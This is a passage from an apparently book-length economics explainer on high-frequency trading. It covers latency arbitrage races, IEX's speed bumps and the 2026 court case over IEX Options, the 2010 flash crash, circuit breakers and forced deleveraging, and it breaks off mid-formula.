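The market maker loses the race four times in five. Each loss costs it 10 cents, so it loses 8 cents per race on average. Each of the other firms wins one race in five and gains 2 cents on average. Investors pay 10 cents in total, but the firms spend all of it on equipment, so none of them makes a profit.

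If one racer pays 3 cents more for equipment that wins every time, it takes the whole prize of 10 cents, spends 5, and makes a profit of 5 until the others catch up. Once everybody has the better equipment, the prize can support only two racers at 5 cents each. Investors still pay 1 cent each, because the cost of speed does not appear in the equation that sets the spread. By the same reasoning, cheaper equipment would bring in more racers without making trading any cheaper for investors.

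A slow market maker can survive competition in this model. It spends nothing on speed and loses every race. In the example, it earns 10 cents from investors and loses 10 cents to the racers, so it breaks even and investors pay for its losses. The model leaves out traders with private information and a market maker's ordinary running costs, so real spreads would not fall to zero if the race ended.

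### Counting the races

Researchers had to estimate the profits from latency arbitrage one type of trade at a time before anyone measured them across a whole market. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index earned about $75 million a year, but they could not estimate the total for all such trades.

Ordinary market data show the trade that wins a race but not the attempts that lose, because a losing message changes nothing in the order book. So Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message it received and every reply it sent. A trader who goes for an outdated price typically sends an order that must trade at once or lapse. If the order arrives too late, the exchange replies that it has lapsed. A market maker that tries to cancel too late gets a similar reply. A race has occurred when several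 such messages arrive almost together and some succeed while others fail.

The exchange handed over the data in response to a legal demand, and two of the three researchers worked for the Financial Conduct Authority. The records covered the 350 largest companies on the exchange for nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. For the 100 largest, the results were as follows:

- **Frequency.** Each company's shares had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute.
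- **Length.** Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races the winner's message had arrived after the loser's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.
- **Share of trading.** Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume. When the researchers counted messages up to 3 milliseconds apart as part of the same race, the share rose to 44 per cent.
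- **Value.** The average race was worth about £2. Even among the most valuable tenth, the prize started at only about £7, and roughly a fifth of races had lost money one second later.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They accounted for about 80 per cent of the trading against outdated prices but had posted only 42 per cent of those prices. So the money flowed mainly from slower market makers to the fastest firms, as it does in the version of the model where slow market makers survive.

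These small prizes came to about half a basis point of the value traded outside races. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, so an investor who bought £100,000 of shares paid about £5. The researchers measured an average spread of just over 3 basis points, from which they calculated that eliminating latency arbitrage would make trading about 17 per cent cheaper. The calculation assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving, as Chakrabarty and colleagues found they did after the ban on naked access.

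In the study's first version, published by the regulator, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020) estimated that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it applies a relationship between race profits and trading volume, observed over nine weeks in London, to exchanges with different rules and traders. But it also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds, where traders race too. The figure is a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, but it does not measure how much investors lose each year.

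### The industry's reply

Michael Lewis's bestseller *Flash Boys* (2014) accused fast traders of rigging the American stock market. Bill Harts, the head of a lobby group for such traders, answered in 2016 that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth." The London data contradict his claim, at least for the shares and weeks they cover. But they partly support the industry's view that the harm is small, and Aquilina and colleagues wrote that ordinary households need not worry about it when they plan their savings. Large investors have more reason to care, since a 17 per cent saving on trading costs is worth a lot to a big pension fund.

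The long fall in trading costs is a better argument for the industry. Spreads became much narrower as automated trading replaced people on exchange floors. In one of the best-known studies of this, published in 2011, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld examined the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of automatic quote updates in 2003, which made algorithmic trading easier. The exchange introduced the updates for some shares before others, so the economists could compare the two groups. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads for large companies' shares, mainly because market makers lost less to better-informed traders.

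That result fits the model quite well. A market maker with software can correct an outdated price sooner than a person can, so it loses less. This becomes a problem when other traders' software is equally fast and the firms spend money to get ahead of each other. According to Aquilina and colleagues, most of the fall in trading costs happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders were competing over microseconds. An investor today can be much better off than in 1995 and still be paying for a race that brings no further benefit. A remedy should therefore try to end the race while keeping automation.

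### Why exchanges sell speed

An exchange could end the race by changing how it processes orders, which might attract investors. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) explains why exchanges mostly don't make this change. Competition keeps their trading fees low, but they can still make good profits by selling speed, for example by renting out space next to their computers and selling direct feeds of their market data.

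An exchange that made speed worthless would lose this income. It might win more trading at first, but rivals could copy the new design, leaving them all with low trading fees and no speed to sell. Budish and colleagues conclude that an inefficient design can persist even though exchanges compete, because what is profitable for an exchange differs from what is good for the market. An earlier version, *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2019), also reported that American exchanges' fees and speed sales were consistent with the model.

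Competition forces trading firms to keep buying equipment, because a firm that stops loses the race and the income that came with it. Exchanges, however, keep the present design mostly to protect a profit. More competition between exchanges of the same kind would not necessarily help, since they already compete hard on fees.

A new exchange has no income from selling speed to protect. Investors Exchange (IEX) opened its American stock exchange in 2016 with a built-in delay to hinder latency arbitrage. By the third quarter of 2026 it had more than 4 per cent of all US share trading and about 8.5 per cent of on-exchange trading, according to OCC (2026), a clearing house for options. These market shares are modest after ten years, but they show that an exchange can slow its customers down and stay in business.

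### Batch auctions and the Taiwan dispute

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with batch auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect all the orders that arrive during each interval and clear them together at a single price. It would treat them as simultaneous, so arriving first within the interval would bring no advantage.

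Suppose the share in the example was worth $10.00 and the market maker was offering to sell it at $10.01 when its value jumped to $10.11. In continuous trading, the fastest racer buys at $10.01 and gains 10 cents. In a batch auction, the market maker usually has time to cancel before the interval ends. If it doesn't cancel in time, several racers must outbid one another for the share. Their bids push the price up toward $10.11, so the market maker receives most of the 10 cents that the fastest racer would have gained.

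Speed would still matter at the very end of an interval. In an interval of a tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds. That happens about one time in 10,000, so few firms would build a line of microwave towers to gain that advantage.

The case for batch auctions is less settled when some traders have private information. Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022), in *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, modelled market makers who face both latency arbitrage and better-informed investors. Without informed investors, batch auctions lowered trading costs, as in the original model. But real markets contain both risks, and the effect of each depends on the market's design, so a regulator cannot work out from theory alone how much investors would save.

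Taiwan offers some evidence from a real market that made the opposite change. On 23 March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. The economists Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko concluded that the switch harmed liquidity, as the model predicts. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm that does much of its business in continuous markets, concluded that the switch improved the market. Citadel's interest in the answer is a reason to examine its method closely, but the method could still be sound.

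The date of the switch weakens the evidence for both sides. In March 2020 the pandemic was causing panic in financial markets around the world, and spreads widen when prices move violently. Comparing the weeks after the switch with a calm January is likely to make continuous trading look harmful, while comparing them with the worst days of mid-March is likely to make it look beneficial, because markets later calmed down anyway. The whole exchange switched on one day, so no similar Taiwanese shares were still trading in auctions to serve as a comparison.

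Shares on a foreign exchange could fill that role, but only if the pandemic affected trading there in the same way and at the same time. That is a strong assumption because countries had outbreaks and lockdowns on different dates. Taiwan's auctions also lasted five seconds, fifty times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested. An investor may care about a five-second delay but would hardly notice the shorter one. So even an undisputed result from Taiwan would be an imperfect test of their proposal.

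### Speed bumps

A less drastic remedy is to keep continuous trading but delay some of the messages. IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which adds 350 microseconds. IEX's software receives prices from other exchanges without this delay, so it can correct a market maker's outdated offer before the racers' orders arrive. The coil alone would not protect market makers, because their own corrections pass through it too.

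The delay is 350 microseconds because a signal takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. News of a price change elsewhere reaches IEX's software and the fastest trader at about the same time, but the trader's order must then pass through the coil, so IEX can often correct the price before the order comes out.

Evidence from the IEX stock exchange suggests that the software identifies the right moments. It detected that a price was about to change during only 0.007 per cent of the trading day, yet 24 per cent of IEX's trading took place in those moments. Ordinary investors could hardly time their orders so precisely. A federal appeals court in Washington relied on this evidence in 2022 when it rejected Citadel's challenge to IEX's system for publicly displayed share orders.

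Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, took a different approach in 2019. For some options, it imposes a delay of a millisecond or more only on orders that would trade against a standing offer, and lets corrections and cancellations through at once. This asymmetric delay gives market makers time to correct their prices, so the exchange does not have to predict where the price is going. But it also lets a market maker withdraw an offer after a customer has sent an order to accept it, so customers may find that the best price on the screen is often not available.

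### The court case over IEX Options

In September 2025 the SEC approved IEX's plan for a second exchange, IEX Options, with the same 350-microsecond delay. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but around 1.5 million options, because each share has options with many prices and dates. When the price of one share changes, a market maker may have to correct its offers on hundreds or thousands of options.

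IEX's tool for this is the Options Risk Parameter, which is optional for market makers. It compares a share's price with the prices of its options on other exchanges. If an option's price seems about to change in a way that would hurt the market maker, IEX cancels the offer or moves it to the predicted new price, as the market maker instructed in advance.

Citadel, which handles about 30 per cent of US trading in options on shares, asked the federal appeals court in Atlanta to overturn the approval. The court refused on 29 May 2026. Judge Rosenbaum's opinion in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) rejected all of Citadel's arguments, but some of them are stronger as economic arguments than as legal ones.

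Citadel first objected that the SEC had no measurements of latency arbitrage in options. The court accepted other evidence, including letters from five options market makers calling it common and costly. One said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce losses from latency arbitrage, and Volant Trading wrote that the "escalating costs and arms race" had forced it out of the business. The SEC had no such evidence when it predicted that careful brokers would give in to naked access. IEX also submitted figures showing that the number of options market makers had fallen over ten years and that their spreads had nearly doubled. But IEX had an interest in the outcome, and many things besides latency arbitrage could have widened the spreads.

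Another argument concerned how often the tool would affect ordinary investors. IEX calculated that it would affect offers for less than 0.001 per cent of the day on average, though this could reach 0.2 per cent for certain options. Citadel replied that the SEC should have counted orders instead of time, since ordinary investors might also trade most when share prices are moving. The court said this was possible but that Citadel had offered no evidence for it. A count of orders would also be hard to interpret, because the tool is supposed to stop many of latency arbitrageurs' orders.

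Citadel's complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. The tool protects a market maker when the old price has become too generous to customers, but leaves the old price in place when it has become too favourable to the market maker. Citadel called this a "one-sided repricing privilege." Brokers also cannot simply avoid IEX, because an exchange must generally send an order elsewhere if another exchange displays a better price. The court answered that market makers have to keep offers open on a huge number of options, and that other investors should also benefit if market makers respond with better prices. But the court was predicting how market makers will behave, and if they keep the savings, customers will have given up some good prices and received little in return.

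The ruling does not settle these economic questions, because the court had to uphold the SEC's findings if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, even if another would disagree. Rosenbaum also attributed the $5 billion estimate to the Financial Conduct Authority. The estimate came from a paper by Aquilina and colleagues, which carried the regulator's notice that such research may not represent its position.

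The dispute also indicates who would support a slower market. The five market makers complained about the race, and a group of pension funds and other large investors called latency arbitrage a "tax on liquidity." Citadel opposed the delay, and three exchanges that would compete with IEX Options supported Citadel in court. This is roughly what the theory of exchange competition predicts. The slower firms are also self-interested, since the delay protects them from faster rivals. Unlike the hockey players, who nearly all wanted the helmet rule, some of the largest participants in this market want the race to continue. Many firms, though probably not all, seem to be racing against their will.

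IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC, which clears its trades. IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* page gave a tentative plan to add options in six stages by 30 October. IEX also said it expected market makers to use the tool for some of their offers but not necessarily all. By early December nobody appeared to have published a comparison of IEX's options spreads with those on other exchanges. If IEX kept to the plan, researchers could compare options that had joined with those still waiting, much as Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld did in New York. But with only four weeks between the first and last stages, they could detect only a fairly large and immediate effect.

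## Market makers without obligations and the 2010 flash crash

For most of the twentieth century, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigned each stock to one floor trader, called the specialist, who had to keep trading in it orderly. If there were sellers but no buyers, the specialist had to buy. This duty was a safety margin because it protected everyone who needed to sell and could cost the specialist a lot of money on a bad day. By 2010, fast electronic traders without such a duty had taken over most of the specialists' work. On 6 May of that year, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash.

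### How privileges paid for the specialist's duty

The specialist had to trade with its own money when the public's orders did not match, and to stand aside when they did. In return, floor trading in a share passed through the specialist's post, where it saw the waiting orders before anyone else and could decide how to respond to them.

A specialist's privileges could make it profitable to accept a duty to buy in falling markets. In an invented example, a specialist trades a million shares a day and its privileges earn it an extra 2 cents on each. Over 250 trading days it gains $5 million, which covers $4 million of losses from buying in falling markets. If competitors push the extra gain down to half a cent a share, the specialist gains only $1.25 million and loses money by fulfilling the duty. Competition can therefore undermine the duty even if no one decides to abolish it.

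Until 2005, an SEC rule shielded the exchange from some of this competition. Other markets generally could not trade at a worse price than the one the exchange displayed, even if they had to wait for people on its floor to respond. Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, limited this protection to prices at which a computer could trade immediately. The NYSE began to offer fully automatic trading at its displayed prices in October 2006. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) gave figures for the exchange's listed shares before and after these changes.

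| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| **NYSE's share of trading** | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| **NYSE's average time to fill a small order** | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| **Daily volume on all markets** | 2.1 billion shares | 5.9 billion shares (January to October) |
| **Average trade on all markets** | 724 shares | 268 shares (January to October) |

These figures imply that the NYSE handled about 1.7 billion of these shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009. Its volume fell slightly, while the growth in trading went to its rivals. The specialists no longer saw most of the orders, and they earned less on each share as spreads narrowed. These changes probably hurt them more than the small drop in volume. In 2008 the exchange replaced the specialists with designated market makers, who have lighter duties and no advance look at incoming orders.

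Competition and a change in regulation weakened the specialists' duty, but it is less clear how much protection investors lost. After the crash of October 1987, a presidential task force found that specialists' performance had varied widely, with some buying as prices fell and others selling. In 2004, five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges that they had traded for themselves at the expense of customers' orders. So the exchange had not enforced the duty well, and investors were paying for a privilege that some specialists abused. Investors also gained from the narrower spreads that came with automation.

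The firms that replaced the specialists had neither their privileges nor their obligations. The SEC also pointed out that a dealer that trades directly with customers may feel pressure to keep trading with them in a bad market because it wants their future business, while a fast firm that trades anonymously on an exchange has no such relationship to protect. In January 2010, the SEC asked whether these firms' offers were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed." The flash crash provided part of an answer less than four months later.

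### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began on May 6, 2010, in futures on the S&P 500 index. The most heavily traded of these was the E-mini, a contract worth about $55,000 that day. Traders used it to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against a fall. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the events in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Times below are New York time.

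- **2:32 pm.** Share prices were already falling on worries about European government debt. A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its software aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- **2:32 to 2:41.** Fast traders and others bought the contracts. The fast traders built up a net holding of about 3,300.
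- **2:41 to 2:44.** The fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** Fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly passing them back and forth, but their net purchases were only about 200.
- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of standing offers to buy remained, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds.
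- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed, and the price steadied and began to rise.
- **3:08.** The E-mini was almost back to its price before the fall.

The fund's software treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts around. Suppose other people trade *V* contracts a minute and each contract the fund sells changes hands *k* times, including the first sale. The fund's sales per minute, *s*, then settle at

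*s* = 0.09(*V* + *ks*), or *s* = 0.09*V*/(1 − 0.09*k*).

If *V* is 10,000, the fund sells 989 contracts a minute when each one changes hands once, 1,636 when each changes hands five times, and 9,000 at ten times. Above about eleven times, sales have no stable level and accelerate until the fund runs out of contracts. These figures are invented, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported the same mechanism from the official findings, with the software selling more as volume rose.

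The size of the sale does not explain the crash by itself. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, or some 2,700 a minute, when trading paused. The main change after the pause was that buyers returned, and the price rose even as the fund sold the other 40,000 contracts in roughly the next six minutes, more than twice as fast.

Researchers also disagree about the fund's role. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never sent orders that traded immediately against existing ones, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders did. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, including some on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

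### Trades at one cent

While the E-mini was recovering, a second collapse was under way in individual shares and exchange-traded funds, whose own shares trade like a company's. Many firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Staff then had to judge whether the data were reliable, how much risk the firm could bear and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Some market makers widened their spreads, and others left altogether.

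Registered market makers still had to display a price to buy and a price to sell, but this duty had become a formality that they could satisfy without protecting anyone. Many used stub quotes, which are placeholder prices such as one cent to buy and $100,000 to sell, set where nobody expected to trade. When the real offers disappeared, other firms' software traded at the placeholders. The minutes of a meeting held by the SEC and CFTC (2010) describe one share whose buying prices fell almost to zero within five seconds and stayed there for ten seconds or more.

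The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost about $1 trillion in value, CNNMoney reported. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but a sale at 59 per cent below the earlier price still stood. Cancellation could also leave a trader who had bought one share and sold a related one with only one of the two trades, and fear of this was a reason to stop trading.

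The NYSE did have its own pause, which slowed trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, to give buyers time to arrive. No other exchange did this, so orders could go elsewhere. The NYSE handled a quarter of the trading, and its pause could not stop prices from falling on the other exchanges. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported that regulators initially suspected this mismatch had made the crash worse, though their final report did not find it to be a dominant cause.

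### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), tested whether the fast traders changed their behaviour during the crash. They had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They searched more than 15,000 accounts for those that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. To qualify, an account had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the first three days, end the day with a net position no larger than 5 per cent of its volume on average, and stay close to that position throughout the day. They labelled the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the others, about 190 on a typical day, market makers.

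The 16 accounts made up 34 per cent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on 6 May. But total volume more than doubled that day, so they traded at least two-thirds more than usual. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000. As prices fell, long-term investors sold nearly 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Other traders bought most of the excess. Many of them were probably selling shares at the same time, which spread the selling from futures to the stock market.

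The researchers then compared each group's purchases in every second with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. They found no significant change in this relationship for the 16 fast accounts while prices were falling, but it did change for the market makers. The fast traders normally held very little and sold quickly when they had too much. They did the same on 6 May, so they did not have to panic or change their habits to make the crash worse.

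The fast accounts also usually traded differently from a textbook market maker. On the earlier days, they made 34 per cent of all purchases that traded immediately against standing offers, but 58 per cent of those made just before a price rise. Kirilenko and colleagues consider this consistent with latency arbitrage.

The study has an important limit as evidence about lost duties. The E-mini had been an electronic market since it began in 1997 and had never imposed duties on market makers, so competition had not removed any. The study shows how traders without duties behaved under pressure, but it has no comparison group of traders with duties. A duty alone would probably not have been enough either. A firm that can safely hold 4,000 contracts cannot buy 34,000 just because a rule requires it. It would have to keep much more capital in reserve all year, and somebody would have to pay for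 that. In a theory by Huang and Wang, which the study cites, market makers keep too little capacity for a sudden wave of selling because being present all the time is expensive.

### Fast traders in other sudden price moves

The flash crash was one unusual afternoon and could give a misleading impression of fast traders. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined many sudden price moves, using Nasdaq's classification of which firms were fast traders. It found that, on average, these firms supplied liquidity by trading against the imbalance that slower traders had created, and it found little evidence that fast traders caused the moves.

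When several shares moved sharply at the same time, however, fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied. This makes sense for a firm with limited capital. It can buy one falling share and offset the risk by selling similar ones, but this doesn't work when everything is falling together. Fast traders are therefore more helpful when one company's shares fall sharply than in a market-wide panic, when investors most need buyers.

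The length of the price move may also matter. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied crashes lasting 1.5 seconds in 74 Nasdaq shares between 2008 and 2010. By their measure of buying and selling, fast traders made these crashes significantly worse, and slower traders helped prices recover. Desagre and colleagues called the overall picture ambiguous. A firm that sells in the first second and buys back later could look harmful or helpful, depending on when the measurement ends.

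In the French market, *Do designated market makers provide liquidity* (2026) found that investment banks trading for themselves, or clients using sponsored access, started most sudden falls. Prices did not fully recover, which indicates that their selling often reflected real information. So not every steep fall is a failure of market making, and a duty to buy from informed sellers would force a market maker to overpay.

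### Do obligations still protect investors?

*Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) compares separate trading halts on two American exchanges in the same week of July 2015. One exchange relied on volunteers to supply liquidity, while the other, the NYSE, had designated market makers. The comparison is an unusually good test because software faults, not market conditions, caused the halts, and the rest of the market stayed open both times.

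Liquidity across the market did not change when the exchange with voluntary market makers stopped trading, but when the NYSE stopped, liquidity fell on the other exchanges too. This happened even though the NYSE's designated market makers have only mild formal duties, much weaker than those of the old specialists.

The NYSE halt lasted from 11:32 am to 3:10 pm on 8 July. According to the SEC (2016), the day's total volume in NYSE-listed shares was well within its normal range because trading moved elsewhere, so anyone looking only at volume would have seen nothing wrong. However, the NYSE is the home market for its shares and runs their closing auction, and traders might have been cautious simply because they didn't know when it would reopen. This is hard to rule out when comparing only one halt of each kind.

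*Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (2018) supports the same conclusion with a different method, using a sudden change in the terms of designated market makers' contracts with the NYSE. Terms that drew the market makers further into trading led to narrower spreads and more shares on offer near the best price. Most of the improvement took place on other exchanges, so the NYSE bears the cost of the arrangement while much of the benefit goes to its rivals' customers. Because of this externality, an exchange would tend to buy less of this protection than investors as a whole would want.

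Companies can also pay for the duty themselves. On the Paris exchange, smaller companies could hire a dealer who promised to keep quoting prices. *The Value of the Designated Market Maker* (2005) found that their shares traded more often and that buy and sell orders matched better after the dealer arrived. A small company may be willing to pay because it gains directly from having shares that are easier to trade, but nobody has the same reason to pay for a buyer of last resort for the whole market.

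Mackintosh (2020), in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?*, questioned whether designated market makers calm volatile trading, since most of the orders that reach them arrive around the opening and closing auctions. Mackintosh is chief economist at Nasdaq, which competes with the NYSE for company listings, so he has a conflict of interest. But the studies of halts and contracts measured liquidity mainly in ordinary conditions, so they do not show that designated market makers would have stopped the flash crash.

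### Price bands, halts and the ban on stub quotes

After the crash, regulators introduced pauses and limits that applied on every exchange at once, so no exchange would lose orders by pausing trading. They mostly did not try to restore the specialist's duty.

In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading any large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. The pause began only after somebody had traded at the bad price. Since 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down has kept trades within a band around the average price of the last five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, and it is wider for smaller companies and at some times of day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops on all exchanges for five minutes.

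Suppose a share has averaged $40 and its lower limit is $38. On 6 May 2010, a sell order could use up every real offer to buy and then trade at one cent. Under the new system, it can't trade below $38, and buyers have 15 seconds to respond before trading pauses and another five minutes during the pause.

Regulators also revised the market-wide trading halts. In 2010, a fall of 10 per cent in the Dow would have stopped trading, but not after 2:30 in the afternoon, and the flash crash took place after that time. Since 2013, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the session.

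The ban on stub quotes took effect in December 2010. During most of the day, a registered market maker must now keep its prices within 8 per cent of the best price for shares that the original pauses covered, and within 30 per cent for others. This restores a little of the old duty for all registered market makers. The rule prevents absurd prices, but it does not ensure enough buyers, because a fast firm can trade without registering as a market maker, and a registered one can comply by offering to buy very few shares at 8 per cent below the market.

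### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American share prices dropped sharply at the opening. The price bands led to 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day. Many of the funds fell much further than the shares they held. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Because some shares had not yet opened and others were paused, traders could not tell what the holdings were worth or complete both halves of the trade.

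Some funds were also paused repeatedly. The reopening auction could move the price only so far, so a fund might reopen at the wrong price and soon stop again. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* listed wider limits for reopening auctions on NYSE Arca, the exchange group's main market for such funds, among its remedies. NYSE also planned to speed up automated openings and to stop accepting stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level and had sold for some investors at very low prices. The bands had kept prices from falling to a cent, but they were badly suited to funds whose value depended on many other prices.

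The market-wide halts had their first test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent on four days, and trading stopped each time.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| **9** | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| **12** | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| **16** | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| **18** | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index ended below the level at which trading had stopped, so the halts did not end the selling. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, so the further falls do not by themselves show that the halts failed. The halts were meant to give people time to find buyers and check what they owed, and the trades at one cent did not recur. The halts' effect on the size of the falls is uncertain because nobody can observe the same days without them.

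Critics argue that the prospect of a halt can push prices toward the level that triggers it. An investor who expects trading to stop soon may sell now for fear of being unable to sell later, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam modelled it in 1994. China provided an example in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Trading stopped for the day on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market had been open for less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

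Part of China's problem was probably the small gap between its limits. After the first halt, another 2 per cent fall would stop trading until the next day. In the United States the gap between the first two limits is 6 percentage points, and each of those halts lasts only 15 minutes. The American index never reached the second limit in March 2020. On 16 March it hit the first limit at the opening, too quickly for traders to react to its approach, and on 18 March it recovered part of its loss. These few days suggest that the magnet effect depends heavily on the circuit breaker's design, but they don't prove that it was absent.

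### The proposal to rescind Rule 611

In June 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which had helped to move trading away from the NYSE floor. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argues that the rule has raised costs, encouraged new exchanges and scattered trading among them. In 2005, the SEC had hoped the rule would encourage traders to display their offers, but the share of orders trading against hidden offers has steadily grown.

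The SEC also considers the rule unnecessary, because brokers have fast connections to all the exchanges and a separate duty to seek the best terms for their customers. Paul Atkins, one of the two commissioners who voted against Regulation NMS in 2005, now chairs the agency. Comments on the proposal were due by 17 August 2026, and the commissioners must vote again to rescind the rule.

Rescission would not bring back the specialist. Brokers could more freely ignore a small exchange, which might concentrate trading again, but the firms supplying liquidity would have no new duty to stay in the market. Rescission might also weaken those firms' reasons to display offers, since other markets could ignore the offers and trade at worse prices. The price bands and market-wide halts would remain because they rest on separate rules.

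### Trading through the night

The regular session on American stock exchanges runs from 9:30 am to 4 pm, and most exchanges also offer trading from early morning until 8 pm. The overnight closure works somewhat like a circuit breaker, though it was never designed as one. It gives investors time to read news, brokers time to collect money from customers with losses, and engineers time to repair systems. An exchange that closes overnight may now lose orders to one that stays open.

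Private trading systems and retail brokers already offered overnight trading when the NYSE announced plans in October 2024 to trade for 22 hours each weekday on NYSE Arca. A month later, the SEC approved 24X, a new exchange that planned to open for 23 hours. Nasdaq announced its own plan in March 2025, and in December it asked the SEC to approve a 23-hour day, starting in the second half of 2026. The exchanges appear to have been competing, but they also had customers in Asia who wanted to trade American shares during their own working day. No exchange had said it would rather stay closed overnight if its rivals did, so there is little evidence that they were giving up the overnight pause unwillingly.

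These plans shorten the nightly pause to one or two hours and keep the weekend closure. They came with some protections. The SEC did not let 24X start its night session until the shared data service that publishes prices from all exchanges could operate at those hours. Brokers must warn customers that trading outside the regular session can mean wider spreads and sharper price moves, and Rule 15c3-5 applies at any hour. But regulators designed the price bands, the market-wide halts and the ban on stub quotes for the regular session. Unless they extend these rules, investors will have the weakest protection overnight, when the fewest people are trading.

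An overnight market can have firm price limits, as the one for futures does. The E-mini already traded almost around the clock in 2010, with a 15-minute daily break for maintenance. When it fell 5 per cent overnight before the first halt of March 2020, the exchange's rules barred trades at any lower price until the morning. Overnight trading in shares went less well on 5 August 2024, when a sell-off in Asia led to a surge of orders on Blue Ocean, a private overnight trading system. Blue Ocean had to suspend trading, and brokers in South Korea cancelled many of their customers' trades.

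## Borrowing as profits thinned, from 2007 funds to 2025 crypto exchanges

A trading halt gives traders time to raise money, but those who have borrowed heavily may still have to sell when the market reopens. How much they must sell depends on their own capital. Capital is a safety margin because it absorbs losses before they reach lenders, and because traders with plenty of it don't have to sell in a falling market and push prices down for everyone else. But traders who keep this margin give up the larger positions that the same money could support, and the extra earnings those could bring. Competition may have contributed to thin capital in two very different cases, the losses of computer-driven hedge funds in August 2007 and the mass closing of positions on crypto exchanges in October 2025.

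### How leverage leads to forced sales

Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital and a strategy that earns 10 per cent a year without borrowing. Rivals copy the strategy, and its return falls to 2 per cent. To earn 10 per cent again, before borrowing costs, the fund must hold positions worth $500 million, a leverage of 5. A 20 per cent fall in those positions would wipe out its capital. If borrowing costs 1 per cent, the fund needs a leverage of 9 to earn 10 per cent after interest, and a fall of about 11 per cent would wipe out its capital.

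The fund gets into trouble long before that. If its $500 million of positions lose 5 per cent, it has $475 million of positions and $75 million of capital, so its leverage has risen to 6.3. A lender that allows no more than 5 will make it sell $100 million of positions. In general, a fund with leverage *L* whose positions fall by a fraction *x* must sell

*L*(*L* − 1)*x*

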